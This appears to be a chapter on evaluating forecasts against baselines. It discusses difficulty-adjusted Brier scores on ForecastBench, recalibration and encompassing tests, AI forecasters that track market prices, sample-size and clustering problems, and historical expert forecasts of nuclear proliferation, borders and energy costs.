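On ForecastBench, people and AI models answer different sets of questions, so their plain Brier scores are not comparable. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore adjusts each score for the difficulty of the question. Kevin Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, gives the formula for question i:

adjusted score = Brier score − γᵢ + γ̄

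Here γᵢ is the question's estimated difficulty and γ̄ is the average difficulty. For questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, γᵢ is the Brier score of the market's forecast. For questions generated from data series, the institute estimates γᵢ with a statistical model that treats each score as the sum of a forecaster effect and a question effect. The model can separate the two effects because many forecasters answer each question.

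Suppose the market gave one event a 90% chance and another a 50% chance, and both happened. The difficulties are 0.01 and 0.25, and their average is 0.13. Ana answered only the easy question and said 85%, while Ben answered only the hard one and said 60%. Ana's plain Brier score is 0.02 and Ben's is 0.16, so Ana seems much better. After the adjustment, Ana has 0.14 and Ben has 0.04, because Ben did better than the market and Ana did worse.

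The institute tested several scores on simulated forecasters whose true skill it knew. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports how closely each score's ranking of the forecasters matched their true ranking.

| Score | Correlation with true ranking |
|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 |
| Peer score | 0.81 |
| Brier skill score | 0.78 |
| Plain Brier score | 0.64 |

These figures favour the adjustment, but they come from simulations by the institute that designed it. The advantage also depends on forecasters answering different questions. If everyone answers the same ones, the adjustment changes every average by the same amount, so the ranking is the same as with the plain Brier score.

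The adjustment assumes that a question that is harder for the market is harder for everyone by the same amount. Dominus tested this on 423,396 forecasts and found that when the market's Brier score rises by 0.10, the average forecaster's rises by only about 0.067. Subtracting the full 0.10 therefore gives too much credit to people who answer hard questions. For the superforecasters, the effect was negligible, about 0.0006.

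Adjusted scores can also change after the forecasts are final. The superforecasters on ForecastBench made their forecasts once, in July 2024, and their advantage over the market has stayed the same. But the institute now publishes the result as a Brier Index. Dominus found that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell by 4.7 points in four months of 2026 because the average difficulty of all the questions had risen by 37%. Anyone comparing figures published on different dates could mistake this for a decline in accuracy.

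The adjustment is also limited in how well it can compare forecasters who answered none of the same questions. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so the comparison between them depended entirely on other models that had answered both sets.

*An IRT forecasting model* takes a related approach, estimating forecasters' expertise and the difficulty of events on the same scale. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners estimate students' ability and the difficulty of test items together.

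Most of this machinery is unnecessary for comparing forecasters with a baseline. A simple rule can produce a forecast for any question it suits, so the evaluator can apply it to the same questions each person answered and take the difference in scores. Kevin Murphy found that question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variance in performance, and he recommends paired comparisons of this kind. To measure the uncertainty, he repeatedly drew a random sample of the questions, with replacement, and recalculated the average difference each time. If several AI questions depend on the same unexpected event, the evaluator should draw them as a group, or the result will look more certain than it is.

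The adjustment is more useful for comparing experts with superforecasters when each group chose which questions to answer. But it shows whether either group beats a base rate only if the evaluator includes the base rate as another forecaster.

### What to report

Hamill and Juras advise authors to describe their calculations fully, since small changes in method can change the results dramatically. For judgments about AI, a report should include:

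- the baseline's exact rule, its data and the date when the evaluator fixed it
- the number of questions, how the question writers chose them and the share of events that happened
- the mean scores of the forecasters and the baseline, as well as the skill score
- the average gain in bits, with any limit on extreme probabilities
- separate results for groups of questions with very different base rates
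- results against at least one other reasonable baseline
- a range of uncertainty from paired comparisons, with related questions grouped together
- a check that the baseline, entered as if it were a forecaster, gets a skill of zero

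## Testing whether judgments add anything to the baseline

An expert's judgments can have negative skill and still contain information that the baseline lacks, as with the rain forecasts for Niamey. Suppose a set of AI questions is split into two groups of equal size. Events happen on 20% of the questions in the first group and 5% in the second, so the overall base rate is 12.5%. An expert gives a probability of 40% to every question in the first group and 20% to every question in the second.

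| Forecast | Likelier group | Other group | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0.109 | 0% |
| Expert, as stated | 40% | 20% | 0.135 | −23% |
| Expert, recalibrated | 20% | 5% | 0.104 | +5% |

The expert knew which events were more likely but greatly overstated the chance of all of them. Miscalibration added 0.031 to the expert's score, while discrimination reduced it by only 0.006.

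### Recalibrating the judgments

To recalibrate a forecaster, the evaluator replaces each stated probability with the share of such events that actually happen. Experts usually give many different probabilities, so the evaluator fits a curve. A common choice is Platt scaling, which fits a straight line on the log-odds scale:

log-odds of the event = a + c × log-odds of the stated probability

For the expert above, a is −0.74 and c is 1.59. This rule turns 40% into 20% and 20% into 5%, and it would turn 30% into 11%. A negative a lowers every forecast, a c above 1 spreads the forecasts out, and a c below 1 pulls them together.

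In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) applied Platt scaling to an AI forecasting system because language models' forecasts tend to be too close to 50%. A model might forecast 60% when the true chance is 85%. People's forecasts can also be consistently biased. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) gives political experts' median forecasts alongside versions corrected for the experts' pessimism.

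The evaluator should fit the rule on one set of questions and score the result on another. Fitting and scoring on the same questions gives the expert the benefit of hindsight, just as computing a base rate from the outcomes gives that benefit to a baseline.

The rule may also fail on different kinds of questions. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, warn that the usual ways of separating calibration from discrimination suit repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain, and don't carry over easily to tournaments with many topics. The rule would turn the XPT experts' 3% chance of extinction into 0.19%. But the rule comes from forecasts of 20% and 40% on ordinary questions, so there is no good reason to trust it at 3%, especially on a question about extinction.

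### The encompassing test

Recalibration is not enough when the baseline varies from question to question, as a trend does. An expert who simply reads forecasts off the trend would look informative after recalibration. The evaluator therefore needs to put the baseline and the judgment into the same regression:

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the baseline + c × log-odds of the judgment

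Economists call this a test of forecast encompassing. A baseline encompasses a judgment if the judgment gets no weight once the baseline is in the regression. The test has five steps:

1. Divide the resolved questions into two sets, keeping closely related questions together.
2. On one set, fit the regression with the baseline alone.
3. On the same set, fit it again with the judgment included.
4. Use both fitted rules to forecast the other set, and compare their scores.
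5. Swap the two sets, repeat, and average the results.

If the rule that includes the judgment does better, the expert has information missing from the baseline. If b is also close to zero, the expert has probably already taken the baseline into account, and the evaluator can use the recalibrated judgment alone. If both weights are clearly positive, each forecast contains information that the other lacks.

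The forecaster in the first section copied a trend rule but softened 99% to 90% and 1% to 10%. Those forecasts beat the rule on the Brier score, but they correctly fail this test. On the log-odds scale, they are the rule's forecasts multiplied by 0.48, so they add nothing to the rule once the regression fits b.

The weight c can be hard to estimate if the judgments are close to the baseline, because the regression can't separate their contributions. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, estimated c for hundreds of AI forecasters on random halves of the same questions. The forecasters' rankings by c on the two halves had a correlation of only 0.22, compared with 0.87 for rankings by Brier score.

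Measuring how much the judgment improves the fit, as an information gain in bits, is more reliable. For the expert in the example, the gain over the base rate is 0.039 bits per question. If the evaluator fits and scores on the same N questions, even a useless judgment appears to gain about 0.72/N bits on average. With 38 questions, that is 0.019 bits, or half of this expert's real gain. The evaluator should therefore subtract this amount or score on questions that weren't used for fitting.

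The evaluator has to cap forecasts of 0% and 100%, as with the log score. If none of the events has happened, as with AI catastrophes, the regression can't estimate any of the weights.

### Averaging the judgment with the baseline

A simpler way to combine the two forecasts is to average them. If the judgment has weight w and the baseline has weight 1 − w, the average has a Brier score of

(1 − w) × baseline's score + w × judgment's score − w(1 − w)G

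where G is the mean squared gap between the two forecasts. The more they disagree, the more the average gains from the last term. It follows that a judgment deserves some weight whenever its score is worse than the baseline's by less than G.

In the example, the expert's score is 0.026 worse than the base rate's, and G is 0.041. The best weight on the expert is 18%, which gives a skill of +1.3% without any recalibration. Equal weights would give about −2%, so the evaluator should choose the weight using separate questions.

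Alur and colleagues tested their forecasting system on 322 questions from a prediction market, asking each one on five different dates. The system's Brier score was 0.126, worse than the market's 0.111, but combining the two gave a better score than the market alone. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) reports a similar gain from combining market prices with a language model's forecasts of which words would come up on companies' earnings calls.

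An improvement from averaging the judgments with the baseline is weaker evidence that the judgments add information than a positive result from an encompassing test, because averaging can also correct a badly calibrated baseline. For example, if the base rate available at the time was 5% and 12.5% of the events happened, mixing in a constant forecast of 40% would have improved the score, even though that forecast contains no information about any particular question.

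### Good scores earned by copying

A forecaster can also score well without adding anything to the baseline. Half of the 500 questions in each round of ForecastBench come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. For the tournament leaderboard, the Forecasting Research Institute gives forecasters the market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due. These prices are accurate, so anyone who repeats them scores well.

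Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and that 26 of its 122 forecasts matched the price exactly. GPT-4.5 was the top model on market questions at the time, although several newer models were on the leaderboard. ForecastBench's original rules rewarded copying even more directly, because they scored each forecast on an unresolved market question by its squared distance from the crowd's latest forecast (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024).

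Dominus measured how much the prices help. The institute runs its own AI models twice on the same questions, with and without the price. The models scored 51.5 on the Brier Index without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models' changes to the price lowered the score.

In August 2026, Dominus compared 527 entries with the market and found that 442 scored significantly worse than the price. None scored significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, a system from the company Cassi AI and the median superforecaster forecast appeared to beat the price. But about two of the roughly 90 entries that were not clearly worse than the price would appear to beat it by luck, even if none had a real advantage.

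Dominus argues that these two results should be taken at face value because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. The argument works well for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human comparison since 2024. It is weaker for Cassi, which drew attention because it was already at the top of the leaderboard.

The superforecasters' edge over the market is small and uncertain. On 57 resolved market questions, their median had a Brier score of 0.083, compared with the market's 0.100. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.002 to 0.035, and all the forecasts come from a single round in July 2024.

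The count of 442 also overstates how badly the other entries did. Dominus describes them as losing to the price they were given, but the scores use the price on the day the forecasts were due. That price is ten days newer and more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 over 3,175 questions, compared with 0.084 for the older one. An entry could therefore score worse than the market even if it matched the price it was given. Against the older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard did no better than copying it would have, though this count doesn't test for statistical significance.

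A close match to the market price also does not prove that a forecaster copied it. Two good forecasters will often agree, and about half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which leaves little room to improve on the price.

An encompassing test better separates knowledge from copying. Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting systems, ran one on about 371,000 AI model forecasts from 25 rounds of ForecastBench. After a small-sample correction, the models added about 0.002 bits of information per forecast to the market price, and newer models added no more than older ones. Showing a model the price improved its Brier score in all 17 model families tested, but the information the model added to the price stayed close to zero.

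On the same test, superforecasters added about 0.13 bits. When Vaticinus Research used the same 56 questions for both groups, the superforecasters still added 0.12 bits and the models added nothing, although the confidence interval for the gap was wide (0.006 to 0.26 bits). Part of the superforecasters' gain could come from correcting known biases in market prices, such as a tendency to overprice long shots. They would not need private knowledge of the events to do this.

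These results seem to conflict with those of Alur and colleagues, whose AI system did add information to market prices. Research may explain the difference. Their system searches the news repeatedly and combines several forecasts, while most models in the other study had no search tools. Vaticinus Research found that outside teams' systems, many of which do research, added slightly more than the plain models, but this advantage almost disappeared when the best round was excluded.

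Evaluators can avoid much of the problem by collecting judgments before showing anyone the baseline. In a survey of AI experts, they could ask for a forecast, then show the trend line and ask again. The first answers would show what the experts know without the trend, and the second would show whether the experts can improve on it.

### AI forecasters as a baseline

Markets rarely cover the questions researchers want to ask about AI, but an AI forecaster will answer any question at little cost. It is also harder to beat than a base rate because it can use recent news. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

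"Indistinguishable" here means that the institute couldn't reject the hypothesis that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters (p-values ranged from 0.14 to 0.41). With so much uncertainty, it couldn't have ruled out a modest difference either.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, disputed the comparison. In Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, it objected that:

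- the superforecasters' forecasts were two years old, and they made them mostly alone and with little updating, although they normally work in teams and revise their forecasts
- some "market questions" are really data questions, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record
- nobody had checked whether the top systems were forecasting independently or relying on market prices

Good Judgment also cited a Financial Times test on U.S. interest-rate decisions in which an AI system only matched the market. The system had reportedly relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports another objection from some superforecasters. They argued that because the institute tests many AI systems every two weeks, one will eventually beat a fixed human score by chance.

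Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but these are reasonable objections to the claim of parity. Most of them matter less if the AI forecaster is only a baseline, since a baseline doesn't have to match the best humans. The exception is copying, because an AI system that searches the web may find the experts' own published forecasts. If it uses them, the baseline already includes the experts' judgments, and failing to beat it wouldn't show that they know nothing.

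Metaculus runs a cleaner comparison between people and AI. It hides its professional forecasters' answers from the AI systems and chooses the ten best systems using questions that the professionals didn't answer. In spring 2026, the professionals led the AI team by 1.25 points per question on 99 shared questions. The lead in points is 100 times the difference between the teams' average log scores, so the professionals gave the actual outcomes only about 1.3% more probability on average. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that their lead had shrunk to 0.26 points by the summer. Neither lead was statistically significant.

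Some AI systems would make poor baselines. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) tested language models that could use only their training data. Their average forecast had a Brier score of 0.266 on 208 questions, which is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The models' scores were 1.6 to 2.6 times as high as those of market prices, even when the prices came from the date each model's training data ended.

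The evaluator also has to run the AI forecaster when the experts answer. Running it later can leak the outcome, and this is hard to prevent. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking an AI in 2025, as if it were still 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the AI knows the question has already resolved, it can infer that she died before then. Date limits on web searches don't solve this, because pages change after publication. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of their system's search results revealed something from after the supposed forecast date. It is too late to build a fair baseline for the XPT from a current AI system, which may have learned the outcomes of many of the 2022 questions.

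Another reason for caution on questions about AI itself is that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). In summer 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI has since solved one. Experts who predict faster progress than an AI baseline does could beat it for the same reason that they would beat a slow trend line, so the evaluator should keep the trend as a baseline too.

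### How many questions it takes

To turn a paired comparison into a test, the evaluator divides the average difference in scores by its standard error. The standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √n, where n is the number of questions.

The recalibrated expert at the start of this section beats the base rate by an average of 0.0056, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.048. With about 300 questions, that average edge equals two standard errors, so the measured edge would still fall below two standard errors about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting the edge, the evaluator needs about 580 questions.

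Pairing, which means scoring the expert and the base rate on the same questions, greatly reduces the number of questions needed. If they were scored on different questions, chance differences in difficulty would obscure the expert's edge, and the evaluator would need about 14,000 questions for each.

The encompassing test needs fewer questions because it has to show only that the expert can tell the two groups apart. About 75 questions are enough to reach the same two standard errors, but only about nine of the events would happen, so one or two surprises could change the result.

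With the XPT's 38 resolved questions, the standard error in this example would be 0.0078, which is larger than the advantage itself. With so few questions, an evaluator of AI forecasts could detect a large advantage but would usually miss one of this size.

Real tournaments have the same difficulty. The confidence interval for the professionals' 1.25-point lead in the spring Metaculus tournament implies a standard deviation of about 18 points per question. If their true lead were 1.25 points, it would take about 850 questions for the lead to reach two standard errors. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) gives an example in which a noisy forecaster would beat a perfect one, presumably one who knows the true probabilities, 24% of the time over 50 questions.

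### When questions share a cause

All these calculations assume that the questions are independent. AI questions usually aren't, because one surprise about language models can affect many of them. Suppose the questions come in groups of size m, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of r. The evaluator then needs more questions by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)r

With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is three, so the evaluator needs 900 questions instead of 300. If the correlation is 1, each group counts as a single question and the evaluator needs 1,500.

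Asking the same question repeatedly also creates groups. Alur and colleagues had 1,610 forecasts to score, but only 322 separate outcomes.

A clustered test allows for this by treating each group as one observation. The evaluator groups the questions by their likely common causes before seeing the outcomes, averages the score differences within each group, and calculates the standard error from those averages. If the groups differ greatly in size, the evaluator can instead resample whole groups, as with the paired comparisons in the last section. Neither method works well with only three or four groups, because that is too few to estimate how much groups vary. Metaculus instead gives less weight to some questions whose outcomes are likely to be correlated.

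A test that ignores the correlation between questions can make a lucky gambler look skilled. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster who, in 2023, guesses the winner of the next U.S. presidential election and bases every forecast about U.S. politics in 2025 on that guess. The same could happen with AI if, say, 20 questions will all resolve "yes" if progress is fast and "no" if it is slow, and the two are equally likely. An honest forecaster answers 50% and scores 0.25. A gambler who answers 95% to everything has a worse expected score, 0.45, but has an even chance of scoring 0.0025 and finishing far ahead. If the gamble succeeds, a test that treats the 20 questions as independent would give overwhelming evidence of skill, while a clustered test would count the 20 answers as one correct guess.

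## What past technology and geopolitical forecasts show

Evaluators can compare only a few past long-range forecasts with a baseline, because most forecasters didn't state probabilities. The best evidence comes from forecasts of politics and energy costs. Most other studies only count how many predictions came true.

### Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports the best-known test of political experts' forecasts. Tetlock asked 284 experts for the probabilities of political and economic outcomes, mostly one to five years ahead. The answers to each question covered every possibility. For example, a country's economic growth could speed up, slow down or stay about the same. He compared the experts' forecasts with equal probabilities for every answer, with base rates, and with rules that continued recent trends.

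The experts in Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* had trouble beating base rates when forecasting changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. They also struggled to beat experts from other fields who answered the same questions. Commentators often say the book showed that experts do no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts, but Tetlock and colleagues deny that it showed this. The chimpanzee stands for the equal-shares baseline, which is usually an easier test than base rates.

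Tetlock later wrote that the experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the evidence on long-range forecasting for Open Philanthropy, found that the decline was smaller than he had assumed from this claim. Tetlock's book compared forecasts one or two years ahead with forecasts usually three to five years ahead. Only a few ten-year forecasts had come due, so it could not show whether anyone can forecast decades ahead.

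Superforecasters earned their reputation on even shorter horizons. The Good Judgment Project, which first identified them, mostly asked about events one to six months away. Muehlhauser cites an unpublished report on how often its forecasters gave the correct answer more than a 50% chance. The report found that about a year before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did roughly as well as chance. Superforecasters did substantially better and were about as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead. This result is encouraging, but the XPT asked them about events up to 78 years away.

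### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Tetlock also asked a small number of people for forecasts up to 25 years ahead, the last of which came due in 2022. He and his colleagues scored the forecasts on two kinds of slow change: states declaring themselves nuclear powers and national borders changing.

In 1988, 13 people forecast the nuclear status of 21 candidates. Four of the 13 were nuclear specialists, who had spent much of their careers on nuclear weapons, strategy or proliferation. In 1997, 34 people forecast the nuclear status of 21 candidates, mostly the same ones, as well as 40 possible border changes and secessions. Eleven of the 34 were nuclear specialists and nine were specialists in border conflicts. The non-specialists were highly educated generalists.

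The table gives the average Brier scores. Always answering 50% would score 0.25 in every row. The base rates are the hindsight ones described earlier.

| Question | Years ahead | Share that changed | No change | Hindsight base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status | 10 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
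| Nuclear status | 25 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Over all three periods, the nuclear specialists scored 0.034, the non-specialists 0.057 and the base rate about 0.07. The specialists' skill relative to the base rate was therefore about 50%, and the non-specialists' was about 20%. At five years, the specialists tied with the baselines. Only one of the 42 possible changes had happened by then, which left almost no room to improve on the baselines.

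In forecasts about borders, the specialists scored 0.097 and the non-specialists 0.092 (lower is better), a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). Both groups beat the base rate, which scored 0.13, but their skill relative to it fell from about 33% at five years to about 12% at 25 years.

The nuclear specialists won because they were better at telling the candidates apart. Their discrimination was 0.046, twice the non-specialists' 0.023, while both groups were almost perfectly calibrated. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) gives the average 25-year forecasts for each country, including these:

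| Candidate | Declared itself a nuclear power | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | 54% | 75% |
| North Korea | Yes | 52% | 72% |
| Pakistan | Yes | 51% | 71% |
| Iran | No | 46% | 52% |
| Iraq | No | 49% | 37% |
| Saudi Arabia | No | 14% | 6% |
| Japan | No | 10% | 5% |

Tetlock and colleagues tested whether specialists exaggerate the dangers they study, which they might do because alarm makes their field seem more important. Specialists and non-specialists both overestimated the risk of proliferation, but specialists did so less.

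The follow-up also measured how accuracy declined over longer forecasting horizons, using the area under the curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen event received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen non-event. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Between the 5-year and 25-year forecasts, the nuclear specialists' score fell only from 0.98 to 0.97, while the non-specialists' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, both groups' scores fell from about 0.86 to 0.75. Accuracy therefore doesn't decline at a fixed rate, and the subject may matter more than the number of years.

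### How much depends on three countries

The average and spread of each group's forecasts let us estimate how much the specialists' lead depended on India, Pakistan and North Korea, the three countries that changed. At 25 years, a little over half of the lead came from these three countries, and the rest came from giving lower probabilities to countries that didn't change. If none of the three had changed, the specialists would have done slightly worse than the non-specialists, scoring about 0.10 to their 0.09.

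Tetlock and colleagues tested other alternative histories. If Iran had gone nuclear, the specialists' lead would have been slightly larger. If Iran, Iraq, Saudi Arabia and Libya had all gone nuclear, the specialists' lead would have shrunk from 0.03 to 0.02. In consultation with other researchers, Tetlock and colleagues judged that only Iran's outcome could plausibly have been different. This suggests that the three changes were not flukes, but they made these judgments in 2022, when it was easy to see what had happened as inevitable.

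The reported significance of the specialists' lead over the non-specialists (p < 0.001) is also overstated, because the test treats 126 combinations of candidate and period as separate observations. Pakistan and North Korea each appear six times, since people forecast them in two years and over three periods each time. A clustered test would count each country once.

The specialists did better even when the comparison covered only the hard cases, whether these were the three countries that changed or a longer list that included Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya. This helps answer a sceptic who says the list made the task easy because attentive newspaper readers could rule out Sweden or Brazil. Tetlock and colleagues did choose the candidates themselves, and picked slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasters a fair chance.

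For AI risk, the study's biggest limitation is its probability scale. People could answer only in steps of ten percentage points and were told to enter zero if they thought the chance was closer to zero than to 10%. About 65% of answers were zero. Both XPT medians for extinction would have been zero on this scale, so the study provides no evidence that anyone can distinguish between probabilities this small.

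### Experts against trends in energy costs

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared experts' forecasts of what six energy technologies would cost in 2019 with forecasts from four models based on Moore's law or Wright's law. Each model used only data from before its forecast date. The tests of trend rules on past technologies described earlier did not include human forecasters.

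In a study of six technologies, models forecast costs more accurately than experts did. The models' median forecasts were closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, and their ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile were much more likely to contain it. But both experts and models forecast costs that were too high for five of the six technologies. The longest forecasts were ten years ahead, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from a climate research centre involved in the study.

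The models' five wins out of six are weaker evidence than they sound. If the experts and the models had been equally good, the models would still have won at least five times out of six about 11% of the time. The technologies are also related, so the six results are not independent. Meng and colleagues warn against concluding that models beat experts in general.

A range from the 5th to the 95th percentile should contain the actual value 90% of the time, but experts' ranges for future technologies often fall far short of this because they are much too narrow. In Meng and colleagues' forecasts for 2030, the experts' ranges were again generally narrower than the models'. But a wide range will usually contain the actual value even if the forecaster knows nothing, so an evaluator would need a proper score that also penalises unnecessary width to tell whether the models knew more or were just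 less overconfident.

Part of the overconfidence may come from relying on engineers, who know how a technology works but may know less about how quickly customers will adopt it or how governments will support it. Combining their judgments with those of people who study adoption and policy might produce more realistic ranges, though a pilot study is not enough to show that it does.

Forecasts of wind power costs show why an evaluator should check the baseline before blaming the experts. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* compared a 2015 survey of experts with costs in 2019 and 2020, and found that costs had fallen faster than most of the experts expected. For onshore wind, each doubling of capacity over the previous five years had cut costs by about 35% to 46%, two to four times the long-term rate. A trend fitted to the long-term data would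 therefore also have underestimated the decline, and this comparison doesn't show whether the experts did worse than that trend.

Forecasts of battery prices went wrong in the same direction. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* describes a database of 1,100 expert forecasts related to electric trucks, which pointed to battery packs costing about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Prices reached that level in 2024. The paper instead recommends a version of Wright's law in which prices fall by 28% each time cumulative production doubles. Its reason is that the rule fits past prices almost perfectly, but that doesn't show the rule would have forecast them better.

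Experts may be more useful for rating a technology's characteristics than for forecasting its costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method developed by Sievert and colleagues, in which experts rate how complex a technology is and how much customisation each installation needs. The analyst then looks up how fast costs have fallen for technologies with similar ratings. In a test on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. The method resembles using a reference class, with experts choosing the class. But Sievert and colleagues ran the test after the costs were known, and the high overlap could again reflect wide ranges.

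### When a crowd beat the trend

People did better against trend projections in a test on Foretell, a forecasting platform run by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET's *Crowd outperforms projections from historical data in early results* covers the first 16 questions about quantities with historical data. For each, CSET compared the crowd's forecast and a projection from past data with the actual value.

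To make the questions comparable, CSET divided each error by the width of the projection's 95% confidence interval. In an example from RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Crowd performance analysis*, the projection for trade between the United States and China in 2020 was $635 billion, with an interval $151 billion wide. The crowd forecast $510 billion, and the actual figure was $560 billion. The projection's error was 75/151, or 0.5, and the crowd's was 50/151, or 0.3. The crowd correctly expected trade to drop below the trend but overestimated the fall.

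Across the 16 questions, the crowd's average error was 0.34 and the projection's was 0.56, so the crowd's error was about 39% lower. Yet the crowd was closer on only half of the questions, so counting wins would have produced a tie. The crowd must have won by larger margins than it lost by. The trade example suggests that this happened because people can adjust their forecasts when news makes it clear that a trend is about to break, while a projection simply continues the trend.

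The result is consistent with the one for energy costs. The crowd was forecasting over short periods, when news about the current year is useful. The energy experts were forecasting up to ten years ahead, and they mostly failed to foresee that progress would eventually become faster than the trend.

### Predictions counted as hits

Many studies of technology forecasts report a hit rate, the share of predictions that came true. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener said in 1967 were "very likely" to appear by the end of the century. A panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of the forecasts to be good and timely, and the share varied widely between fields.

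This result could reflect poor judgment or considerable knowledge. Suppose that 45 of the 100 innovations appeared. If "very likely" meant 90%, Kahn and Wiener's Brier score was 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. But if only 10% of the innovations that people were discussing in 1967 appeared by 2000, a list with 45% successes shows an impressive ability to pick them out. We can't tell from the hit rate which of these is closer to the truth, because it doesn't include a probability for each prediction or the innovations that Kahn and Wiener left off the list.

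Hit rates from different lists of forecasts are hard to compare. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* checked 40 breakthroughs predicted by *MIT Technology Review* and found that only four had reached $10 billion in sales. It describes these forecasts as less accurate than Kahn and Wiener's, of which more than 40% succeeded. But Kahn and Wiener's forecasts had 33 years to come true, while the magazine's had 10 to 15, and Albright's panel, which judged Kahn and Wiener's forecasts, did not require $10 billion in sales. The magazine may also have chosen more surprising technologies, in which case its low hit rate would be weaker evidence of poor forecasting.

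The problem is clearer in the nuclear and border forecasts because Tetlock and colleagues recorded probabilities for every candidate. They also counted forecasts above 50% as "yes" and those below as "no", so we can calculate hit rates for the same groups.

| Group | "Yes" forecasts that came true | Events missed | All forecasts correct | Correct if always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear specialists | 77% | 26% | 96% | 92% |
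| Nuclear non-specialists | 55% | 59% | 94% | 94% |
| Border specialists | 76% | 63% | 90% | 87% |
| Border non-specialists | 73% | 66% | 89% | 86% |

Positive predictions by the nuclear specialists and the border specialists came true at almost the same rate, but the border specialists missed 63% of the events and the nuclear specialists only 26%. A study that collected only positive predictions would have rated the two groups about equal. The nuclear non-specialists were right 94% of the time, which is no better than answering "no" to every question.

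Other studies look for features of forecasts that are associated with accuracy. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine and found that only forecasting method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts more accurate than long-range ones. However, methods that relied on experts produced the most forecasts whose events eventually happened. Presumably many of these events happened at the wrong time, so how accurate experts appear depends on whether a forecast is scored as correct when the event happens late.

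The comparison between methods also needs a baseline. Forecasters tend to use quantitative methods for things that people already measure, such as computer speed, and expert panels for things that lack measurements. The quantitative forecasts may therefore have been more accurate because their subjects were easier to predict.

Kott and Perconti (2018) are more optimistic. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, they examined several authors' 1990s forecasts of military technology in 2020 and called their accuracy "respectably high". But they published this two years before 2020, and some military technology changes slowly enough that a no-change forecast might also have been fairly accurate.

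Muehlhauser found these studies so hard to learn from that he commissioned another. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, set out to check at least 400 forecasts and test whether accuracy varied with method, time frame and field. The study was preregistered, but Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from it. It treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen around a given year. That works for a new invention, but not for a forecast of the share of German women who would have jobs in 1990.

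Many of the old forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. A chess computer might count, or a machine that did well only on IQ tests. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, and they usually had little incentive to be accurate because nobody planned to check. Even when forecasts were precise, the data needed to score them were sometimes missing or contradictory.

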